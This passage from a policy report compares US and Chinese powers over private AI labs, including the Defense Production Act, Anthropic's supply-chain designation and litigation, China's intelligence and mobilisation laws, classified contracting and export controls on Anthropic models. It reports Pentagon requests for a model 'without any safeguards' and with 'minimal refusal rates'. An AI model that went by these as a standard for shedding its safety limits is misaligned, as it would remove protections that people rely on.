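On the first demand, the government could argue that it wanted the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were part of the service, and that it offered nobody an unrestricted version. The regulations give Anthropic some support, because a supplier may normally reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its established terms of sale, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The government could also rely on its allocation power, which has broad wording about conditions. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the DPA and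 AI, thinks neither side's case is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the allocation wording arguably favours the government.

Forced retraining would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The DPA regulations let a company reject orders for items it does not supply or services it does not perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some federal agencies have claimed that the DPA covers products a company does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly, and it did not. The government's best reply is that the DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

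The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones are a partial precedent. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. But the FBI was relying on a law that only fills procedural gaps, while the Defense Production Act (DPA) expressly allows compulsion. Forcing a company to retrain its model would also raise a free-speech question, because courts have not settled whether a company's choices about how its model behaves count as its own expression.

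Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon was probably making the first demand. The official who spoke to Axios described something closer to the second, a model adapted to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards". No court considered the difference because the government does not appear to have issued a DPA order to Anthropic.

The same distinction matters to the hypothetical American laboratory. If it sold access to its model, a priority order could put the government ahead of other customers. If it used the model only in-house, it could argue that it did not supply the service. A demand for information would be harder to resist, and could give officials a description of the model and the cheaper training method. The laboratory could still publish the method afterwards.

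### The designation and two courts

When the deadline passed, the administration chose to exclude Anthropic. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. The Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

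One of those laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers military procurement and lets the department limit disclosure of its reasons for excluding a supplier. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, applies across the federal government. Companies have to challenge § 4713 decisions directly in a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, so the dispute split into two cases, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Anthropic filed both on 9 March.

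In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the military-procurement designation and both officials' directives on 26 March. On 27 August she permanently struck down that designation and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the department had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and the rules for agency decisions. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

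The D.C. Circuit ruled differently on the other designation, declining to suspend it in April and upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. The statute covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a system, which the majority read to include arranging, operating or controlling it. On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, and the majority treated this as enough influence to create a risk. It also rejected the retaliation claim.

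Almost every AI developer trains and updates its own models. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision on the petition appears to be public, so the Pentagon can keep enforcing its order to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

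Exclusion does not compel a company to do anything, but it can make refusal expensive. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, which was small beside the $14 billion in annualised revenue it reported that February. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which would mean that most of the loss came from other customers. Some defence contractors stopped using Claude before any court had ruled. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly, passing an annualised $47 billion in May. A smaller laboratory would probably have found the pressure harder to withstand.

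### Must Chinese companies help the intelligence services?

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law imposes a general duty to assist intelligence work, which the US Defense Production Act does not. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for the help they need.

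The duty clearly covers private AI companies, but it is less clear what an agency could make one do. Using a model to analyse intercepted messages would count as intelligence work, but building a better model for the army's logistics would not obviously count. In the hypothetical case, an agency might well want access to a model from the Chinese laboratory that finds software flaws, and it could describe that access as support for intelligence work.

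The law does contain limits:

- Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations.
- Article 17 lets officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, but they must return them and pay for their use and any damage. It does not mention software or model weights.
- Article 19 forbids staff to abuse their powers or leak trade secrets.

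None of these articles lists detailed grounds on which a company can refuse a request. Article 27 allows people to report agencies that exceed their authority, but provides no specific appeal to a court. Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work can face a warning, detention for up to 15 days, or prosecution.

The Anti-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, also requires citizens and organisations to assist counter-espionage work and to keep confidential any state or work secrets they learn from it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police and state security agencies collect data for national security. The agencies must first follow what the law calls strict approval procedures. This duty is the closest Chinese counterpart to the DPA's demands for information, although it concerns security and criminal investigations rather than industrial planning.

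According to Geotechnopolit, outsiders have overstated how much security laws such as China's National Intelligence Law affect business. The phrase "in accordance with the law" gives that view some support, since it can mean that an agency needs a specific legal power before it asks for help. But a company would struggle to insist on this reading, because it would have to object to the agency itself or to other authorities without revealing the request to the public.

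There appears to be no published order requiring a Chinese AI developer to assist intelligence agencies under the National Intelligence Law. Article 7 would forbid the developer to disclose secret work, so the lack of published cases is very weak evidence that such requests are rare.

### Mobilisation and requisition

China has stronger powers for war and similar emergencies. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the legislature's standing committee can order full or partial mobilisation if there is a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security. The National Defence Law, revised in 2020, adds threats to "development interests". That phrase could plausibly cover an economic blockade, including one that cut off chips.

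After a mobilisation decision, governments at county level and above can requisition civilian resources if official reserves cannot meet the need in time. The law defines these as facilities, equipment, premises and other supplies that organisations or individuals own or use. Data centres and chips clearly qualify. Model weights might count as other supplies, but the drafters evidently had physical goods in mind.

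Every organisation must accept a lawful requisition. The law exempts personal necessities, homes, and places such as nurseries and orphanages. Officials must return requisitioned property where they can and compensate owners for direct economic losses. A laboratory might therefore be paid for damaged chips but not for falling behind its competitors while the army was using them.

Mobilisation in China can apply to people as well as property. The government can require men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defence service, which includes supporting military operations, unless they are exempt. The US Defense Production Act expressly excludes employment contracts from its compulsory powers, so a president could order a company to do work but could not use the Act to make a particular engineer stay and do it.

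Chinese mobilisation could also reduce what outsiders see, because the authorities may impose controls on information networks, publishing and broadcasting in the affected areas. The mobilisation order would be public, so foreign governments would know that the legal position had changed. China does not appear to have used these powers on an AI company, and they are unlikely to explain anything hidden in peacetime.

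### Pressure without an order

Governments can often get what they want without using a formal power. Baker has observed that merely having the authority can be "sufficient leverage" to reach an agreement. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Their reasons are not public, and some may have wanted the business anyway (see the next section).

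In China, the best-known reports of informal pressure concern travel. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about Chinese progress, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities when they returned. *The Information* reported in March 2025 that some employees of DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports.

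Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and no published order confirms them. They are credible enough to take seriously, but they do not show how many researchers the limits covered or whether the limits are still in place. The *Journal* described advice rather than a complete ban. An employer could also hold passports for its own reasons, such as keeping staff away from foreign competitors, though the timing suggests official concern.

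Chinese officials have formal powers to restrict travel. They can apply the exit rules for people in secret posts, and they can stop any citizen from leaving if they believe the trip could endanger national security and interests. Travel limits on AI researchers therefore don't prove that the researchers work on classified projects. Officials may want to protect unclassified commercial knowledge.

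Travel limits can still reduce openness. Researchers who stay home have fewer informal conversations with foreign colleagues, which are one way outsiders learn about unpublished work. Employees who know that officials will question them after a trip may also say less while abroad.

### What can a company refuse, and who would know?

American companies have clearer ways to challenge a demand than Chinese companies do, and usually more freedom to discuss it. Because refusing a Defense Production Act order can be a crime, a company would probably comply under protest and ask a federal court to suspend the order within days. Chinese law lets companies sue over some requisition and compensation decisions, but courts do not accept cases against acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.

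| Demand | Grounds for refusing | Where to challenge it | Would the public know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US priority order for an existing service | Limited, such as a buyer rejecting normal terms | Federal court | The company can usually disclose it, unless the work is classified |
| US order for an altered model | Strong argument that the company does not supply it | Federal court | As above |
| US demand for industrial information | Few, if the inquiry is properly authorised | Federal court | The company can disclose it, but officials normally keep the answers confidential |
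| US supply-chain exclusion | None; the government stops buying | District court or D.C. Circuit, depending on the statute | Usually, because contractors must comply, though the reasons may be secret |
| Chinese request for intelligence help | The request must be lawful, but there is no list of exceptions | Complaint to the authorities | Probably not |
| Chinese requisition after mobilisation | Exempt property | Courts in some cases, but not against the mobilisation decision itself | The mobilisation would be public; individual demands might not be |
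| Informal pressure in either country | The company is free to refuse in theory | Often nowhere, because there is no formal decision | Mainly through leaks |

The Anthropic dispute became public because people involved spoke to journalists and the company went to court. An American company that gave in to a similar threat could keep the episode private, since the Defense Production Act does not require companies to announce a threat or an agreement. Public disputes therefore probably overrepresent companies that resist, and they give little idea of how often companies in either country agree quietly.

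## How do contracts bring private AI work under secrecy rules?

A company that signs a classified contract agrees to keep the government's secrets and to let officials classify what it produces for them. In the United States, the contract creates the link to the government that the classification rules require. Officials cannot classify the hypothetical American laboratory's discoveries while it works alone, but they can classify new results it produces for an agency. Chinese officials can classify a private result without a contract. Contracts matter in China mainly because they draw civilian companies into military work under military-civil fusion, a policy that joins civilian and military research, industry and procurement.

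### How an American company gets cleared

If a defence agency wants to use the laboratory's flaw-finding model in classified operations, the laboratory first needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that a company is fit to hold classified information. Under the National Industrial Security Program, which sets the rules for contractors doing classified work, an agency or an already cleared company must sponsor the laboratory and confirm that the work requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, then examines the laboratory's owners, managers and premises.

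The laboratory has to disclose its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. If a foreign investor has enough influence to put classified information at risk, the laboratory must limit that influence before it can get a clearance. For a small stake, a board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified matters can be enough. For a controlling stake, the government may require the owner to hand its voting rights to government-approved American citizens. AI laboratories need a lot of capital and some look for it abroad, so this step could be harder for them than for an ordinary defence supplier.

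The laboratory's senior manager, its security officer and everyone who will handle classified material need personal clearances, which normally only US citizens can hold. Frontier laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so some of the people who understand the model best may be unable to work on the classified version. Cleared staff also sign a secrecy agreement that still binds them after they leave.

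Each classified contract comes with a standard security specification form, the DD 254. It specifies the highest level of secrecy involved and whether the company may keep classified material on its own premises. It also refers to classification guides that list which facts about the project are secret. The company's staff apply those guides to the documents they write, but they don't decide for themselves what is secret. The form also bars the company from publicly releasing even unclassified information about the contract without official approval.

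Finally, the laboratory needs secure facilities. Classified data can go only on computers that the government has authorised and keeps apart from the public internet. Some intelligence material also requires a sensitive compartmented information facility, a room or building protected against intruders and eavesdropping. A laboratory can avoid much of the cost of these facilities by supplying its model through a company that already has secure systems. Anthropic's Claude, for example, ran on classified networks as part of Maven, a military toolkit from the software company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

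### Which results become classified?

Under this contract, officials could classify the list of networks the model attacked, the flaws it found in them and any version of the model that the laboratory altered for the agency. They could not classify the commercial model or the cheaper training method, because the laboratory developed both with its own money before it signed. The laboratory could still sell the commercial model to hospitals and banks, and staff without clearances could keep improving it.

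This boundary is harder to apply to discoveries made after the contract begins. Suppose an engineer who is adapting the model for the agency finds a change that would improve any large model. The engineer produced it for the government, so officials could classify it if it also met the other conditions. They could not classify it if a colleague had already found the same change in commercial work. A careful laboratory would therefore do its general research outside the contract and bring in only finished methods.

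As a contractor, the laboratory would also have to send the government information that may need classifying, but officials could still classify only information that meets the ownership condition.

A laboratory can keep classified documents apart from its commercial work more easily than it can keep people apart. A researcher who returns to commercial work after a year on a classified project still knows which approaches worked, and may avoid publishing on related subjects for fear of revealing something secret. A classified contract can therefore reduce how much a laboratory publishes about its unclassified research.

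### Special access programs

A special access program restricts classified information more tightly than its classification level would. Even people with a top secret clearance need approval for the particular program to see the information, and the laboratory's chief executive might not have that approval.

Executive Order 13526, the main American classification order, normally lets only the heads of five departments and the Director of National Intelligence, or their principal deputies, create special access programs. Unless a statute requires the program, these officials must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual access rules are insufficient. The government acknowledges some of the programs but keeps their details secret, and it does not acknowledge that others exist.

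These programs can hide large industrial projects for years. Lockheed developed the F-117 stealth aircraft under one, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge the aircraft until 1988, seven years after its first flight in 1981.

The Pentagon reports on its special access programs to the four congressional defence committees every year and notifies them before starting a new one. But the defence secretary can waive normal reporting for an especially sensitive program and tell only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. A secret AI project could therefore lawfully have only eight overseers in Congress.

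Legislators could also ask contractors, but a recent executive order may make this harder. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, also covers this order, dated 20 November 2026. The order requires contractors to tell the White House and the contracting agency immediately if Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials decide are covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep internal deliberations confidential.

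### Running a commercial model on a classified network

Reports of "secret military AI" can refer to three different activities. The military can run a commercial model on a classified network, tune a model on classified data, or have someone train a frontier model in secret. When it runs a commercial model, the public already knows about the model, and only its military use is secret. Tuning creates a secret version of a known model. Secret training could produce a model whose existence and abilities are unknown to the public.

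The public evidence is strongest for running commercial models. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records on these deals, which the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses such as logistics, intelligence and "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis for tools on classified networks. Many of the pages are heavily redacted.

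The number of suppliers on classified networks then grew quickly. In February 2026 Claude was the only chatbot from a leading AI company on these networks, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. The agreements cover both networks that hold secret data and the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense noted that some companies were still settling the details and that the Pentagon did not disclose start dates or payments.

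Because of its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was not among the eight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael thought relying on a single model had been a mistake, whoever made it.

The public therefore knows which companies are involved, and so does China. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an academic analysis from Fudan University in China, names the same eight companies and two types of network as the American announcement. Outsiders know much less about what the military does with the models.

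Some company staff may know more. OpenAI said in early 2026 that it would run its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve employees with security clearances, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. Those employees could notice misuse and object to it inside the company or to the government, but they could not describe classified operations to the press.

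The government's use of a model can also be secret when the contract is not publicly known. Breaking Defense mentions reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, which has strong cyber abilities, before the public had access to it. If those reports are right, an intelligence agency was using a frontier model that most outsiders could not test.

### Tuning a model on classified data

A model on a classified network can read a secret document and answer questions about it without its weights changing. Tuning changes the weights by training the model further. If the new training data are classified, the model may be able to repeat secrets to anyone who uses it. The government would almost certainly treat the tuned weights as classified, since the laboratory produced them for the government from the government's own information.

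In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified data, according to a defence official cited by MIT Technology Review. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises that report. A company would place a copy of its model in an accredited data centre to be trained on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases, and only with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to test the approach first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. There appears to be no public confirmation that training on classified data has begun.

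The plan conflicts with agencies' usual practice of showing each person only the secrets their job requires. In Fortune (2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gives the example of an analyst working on Iraq, who should not see reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. A shared assistant trained on both subjects might reveal one to people cleared only for the other. Agencies could avoid this by training a separate model for each group, which would multiply the number of secret versions.

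Some military versions of commercial models are publicly known. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* describes ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which the Pentagon offers on GenAI.mil, a secure platform for unclassified work. Nothing announced about these models implies that they were trained on classified data.

A disputed contract clause is rare evidence of what the Pentagon has wanted from a customised model. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that includes a request for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the wording came from an earlier draft and that the company had rejected it. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The Intercept had asked only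 for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

Both accounts agree that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but there is no proof that OpenAI supplied one. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, the expanded agreement still refers to mission-focused models. OpenAI has not published the full contract, and much of the released version is blacked out. Even a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit has therefore not established how the military's version of a well-known model differs from the public one.

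### Training a frontier model in secret

There appears to be no public evidence that the US government or a contractor is secretly training a frontier model from scratch. The contracts and announcements describe prototypes, deployment and customised versions. But a properly hidden program would leave little public evidence, so its absence does not rule one out.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, would permit some of the steps that such a program needs:

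- Where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, agencies may customise a model or develop AI themselves.
- Officials had 90 days to produce a plan for enough advanced computing, including AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements".
- Agencies had 120 days to start exchanging AI data and models with each other across separate secure networks.
- A classified annex on sensitive national security issues was also due within 90 days.

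The memorandum does not order anyone to train a secret frontier model. "Develop AI technologies internally" could mean a small program that sorts satellite images. A high-security data centre could be for running models, which takes many chips, as training does. The annex could concern rival states' AI or the protection of American models. The Biden White House's October 2024 memorandum, which this one replaced, also had a classified annex, so an annex alone does not indicate a new program.

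NSPM-11 also directs the Department of Energy to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched this programme in November 2025 to connect the department's supercomputers and scientific datasets and use them to train AI for research. It is a public programme with private partners, but its founding order requires it to follow classification rules where they apply. The department also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and it is probably the agency best placed to train a large model on secret data entirely on government premises, though a scientific model need not be a frontier general-purpose one.

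Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that private companies built both the computing infrastructure and the models, and that the government "cannot replicate" the technology it depends on (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). If he is right, the government is unlikely to have its own frontier program, and a secret American model would most likely come from a private laboratory working under contract on company-owned chips.

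That could be easier to hide than a new government site. If the hypothetical laboratory used its cheaper method, it would need only about 10,000 H100-equivalents for three months. A large cloud company could take that many chips from an existing data centre without changing how the building looks in satellite images. The cost would also be manageable, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build and Congress gave the National Intelligence Program about $76 billion in fiscal 2024. The government publishes little about that budget beyond the total.

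Staffing would be the hardest part to arrange. The laboratory would need enough American citizens with clearances and recent experience training frontier models, and competitors would notice if many well-known researchers stopped publishing or changed jobs at the same time.

### How military-civil fusion works

China has tried to connect its civilian and defence industries since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods as well. President Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Deng wanted defence companies to help the civilian economy, while Xi Jinping wants the two sectors to work as one system that also strengthens the army.

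In January 2017 the Communist Party's leadership created a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, headed by Xi. The commission sets policy, while other bodies do most of the practical work. These include the Central Military Commission's equipment department, which buys weapons, and the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, which regulates the defence industry.

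A civilian company that wants classified weapons work needs a secrecy qualification, the closest Chinese equivalent of an American facility clearance. The secrecy bureau runs the system with the defence-industry regulator and the military's equipment department. There have been three grades, one for each level of state secret, with the highest allowing top secret projects. Inspectors look at the company's staff, premises, computers and internal rules.

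Foreign ties make it harder for a company to qualify for classified work in China, as they do in the United States. Chinese rules from 2016 bar direct foreign investment in qualified companies and cap indirect foreign holdings at 20%, unless the state makes an exception. Managers and staff on classified projects must be Chinese citizens without permanent residence abroad. A start-up with American venture capital might therefore have to buy out those investors before it could qualify.

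Shared laboratories bring in civilian expertise without requiring companies to supply weapons. In 2018 the internet company Baidu set up a joint laboratory on command and control technology with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company. Tsinghua University, a leading civilian university, announced a military-civil fusion laboratory for advanced defence technology in 2017. The announcements named the partners and the general subject, but not the projects.

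Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often, at least in public. McFaul and colleagues find the reasons unclear and see no change in the goals. The party's constitution still listed military-civil fusion as a national strategy after its 2022 revision, while Xi used the phrase "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities" in his report to that year's party congress. Someone who searched official documents only for the old term would therefore miss much of the policy.

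### What the published Chinese contracts contain

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. They counted a contract as AI-related if it supported the development or use of AI or autonomous systems, so the set includes contracts for drones, data processing and robotics as well as language models.

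In all, 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The study examined the 338 that won two or more. Of these, 243 (72%) were companies that report no state ownership, which the study calls nontraditional vendors. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions, but their contracts were much smaller than those of the state-owned enterprises.

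| Supplier, among the 338 | Total published value | Average contract | Contracts without a published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

The old defence industry still leads. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, and CETC alone won 90 contracts. The institute that shares a laboratory with Baidu won five, including one worth $5.1 million for a system to collect and use large amounts of data. The only newer supplier with at least 20 contracts was iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company whose owners included executives of iFlytek, a larger AI company with a long record of government surveillance work.

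Some of the newer suppliers provide more than office software. Defense One (2025) reports that Tengden, a drone maker that is not state-owned, sold the army a large drone like the American Reaper. It was one of the first known cases of such a company supplying a complete military system. Civilian universities also take part. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes a press report that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 AI-related military contracts in two years, some on drone swarms and tracking fast-moving targets.

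The notices are much less useful for finding secret work because they exclude classified contracts by definition. McFaul and colleagues think the notices almost certainly understate what the military buys. A public contract can also lead to later work that the army awards by invitation or without competition. Public notices may also describe the product only vaguely. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for example, won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm".

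The figures have other weaknesses. Some notices from the first four months of 2023 are missing, and about a quarter of all notices give no price. Companies report their own ownership, and many of the nontraditional vendors probably have informal or hidden state ties. The study also cannot show that fusion policy caused the spread of suppliers, since companies might have sought military contracts anyway.

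The contracts with published prices total $535.5 million, about the cost of building one or two leading models, and cover more than 2,000 purchases, most of them small. The published notices are therefore good evidence that the Chinese military buys a lot of applied AI from civilian companies. They contain no sign of a frontier training program, but such a program would be among the first things the army left out of a public notice.

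### Joining and leaving

American frontier laboratories don't need the Pentagon's money as much as ordinary defence contractors do. They may care more about influencing how the military uses AI, or about the risk of losing other government business. Under NSPM-11, the government also offers threat intelligence, joint security research and help with vetting staff.

A military contract can be attractive to a small Chinese company. McFaul and colleagues mention higher profit margins than in civilian sales, government subsidies, a better reputation and access to later contracts that are not open to everyone. The main commercial risk is American sanctions, but the United States had not sanctioned the vast majority of the newer suppliers in the study.

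An American company can decline a classified contract or let it expire, and its staff can push it to do so. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) uses Google's work on Project Maven, an earlier military programme that used AI to identify objects in images, as an example of conflict between staff and management. After employees protested, Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Google returned to classified networks in 2026, which suggests that a refusal may not last.

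NSPM-11 makes it harder for AI companies to withdraw from military work. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a model the military depends on or change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. A company could therefore stop selling new models but might have to leave an existing one running on a secret network, and its staff would still have to keep the secrets they had learned. The memorandum also requires officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

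There is less evidence about how Chinese companies leave this work. The procurement system does not oblige companies to bid, and thousands of AI companies presumably never do. But a company that already holds state secrets keeps its duties even if it gives up its qualification, and its employees may face limits on new jobs and foreign travel. No Chinese AI company appears to have had a public dispute with the army over military use of a model.

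### Does fusion have an American counterpart?

Critics of China often treat military-civil fusion as something the United States does not have, and they have a good argument about how the system is organised. No American body resembles the Chinese party commission that plans civilian and military development together under the head of state. The Pentagon does not run universities like China's "Seven Sons of National Defense", which are public universities with deep ties to the army and the defence industry and won 114 of the contracts in the CSET study. American companies also can and do take the government to court.

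The argument is much weaker if fusion simply means getting civilian AI into military use. The United States went from one company's chatbot on its classified networks to agreements with eight suppliers in about three months. NSPM-11 calls for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and for making the most advanced models available to national security staff without delay. On the public record, frontier AI companies are more deeply involved in classified work in the United States than in China, where the known contracts are mostly small and go to less prominent suppliers. Outsiders cannot count China's classified contracts, which could change that comparison.

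Either route could support a large secret program. The United States has rich suppliers, huge data centres and special access programs, a legal form already used to hide major projects. China has state-owned defence companies with dozens of research institutes, and its government can protect a private partner's results as state secrets with or without a contract.

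## Can a government restrict a model without classifying it?

Both governments can limit who receives an AI model, and when, without declaring anything about it secret. The United States restricted access to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026. China already makes companies register exports of the core technology of their largest models, and it has proposed requiring a licence for such exports. These controls depend on what a model can do or where it is being sent, so a company cannot avoid them by refusing government contracts and patents.

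The two main methods are export control and pre-release review, in which officials examine a model before the developer offers it to others. Neither gives the model a secrecy level, so staff do not need clearances to work on it, and the company can discuss it publicly and sell it to permitted customers. But people without permission to use the model cannot test it, so they must rely on what the company or the government says about its abilities.

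### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a review process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. It has four stages:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure how good a model is at cyber operations. They also set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
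2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting officials such as the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still under development.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
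4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. A covered model could therefore go from the developer to the government, then to selected companies, and only later to the public. The order sets no length for the partners' stage.

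Officials must accept confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements when they receive a model, which protects the developer's trade secrets. They can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's result without learning how the NSA reached it. The order does not require anyone to publish the results or the names of covered models.

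Participation is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This clause limits only how officials may read section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue an agency for ignoring section 3(c).

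The Congressional Research Service says that major developers might decline to take part in the voluntary review, that its criteria might cover too few models, and that it might be too short to find the risks. Companies that take part may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave.

### The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

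On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power instead, directing Anthropic to restrict access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) compares this with an earlier restriction that Anthropic chose itself. In April, the company had limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations it selected that were doing defensive security work, because it was concerned about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

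The June directive was an export control. Its legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department general authority over exports of commercial technology. The department had no standing rule for model weights at the time. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 had covered some models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but the government rescinded it that May, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). The department apparently acted against one company and its named models instead of applying a general threshold.

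American export law can also affect people inside the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California normally counts as an export to that person's country. A company under an export-control order might therefore have to keep some of its researchers away from a model. If the order also covered online use of the model, the company would have to check its customers' nationalities or close the service to everyone.

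The directive seems to have been aimed mainly at use of the model, since both Shivam and the Congressional Research Service describe it as a limit on access. This goes further than the usual idea of export control, which is restricting the transfer of a file or a machine abroad, because a customer who types questions into an online service never receives the weights.

The restrictions on the American models ended on 30 June. Shenzhen's Commerce Development Promotion Center, a city government body, listed the withdrawal of the export-control order among the week's American measures in its 6 July trade bulletin. Outsiders had lost the chance to test the models, but the models' existence, their makers and the reasons for officials' concern were public.

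Anthropic would have struggled to fight the order in court in those 18 days. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies, although a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers. The department also usually has to keep licence applications confidential. If it had let Anthropic serve some foreign customers under licence, the public might not have learned which ones.

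### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. The White House announced this two days later but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmark and the thresholds are classified, and the government also withheld the framework itself, although it is unclassified.

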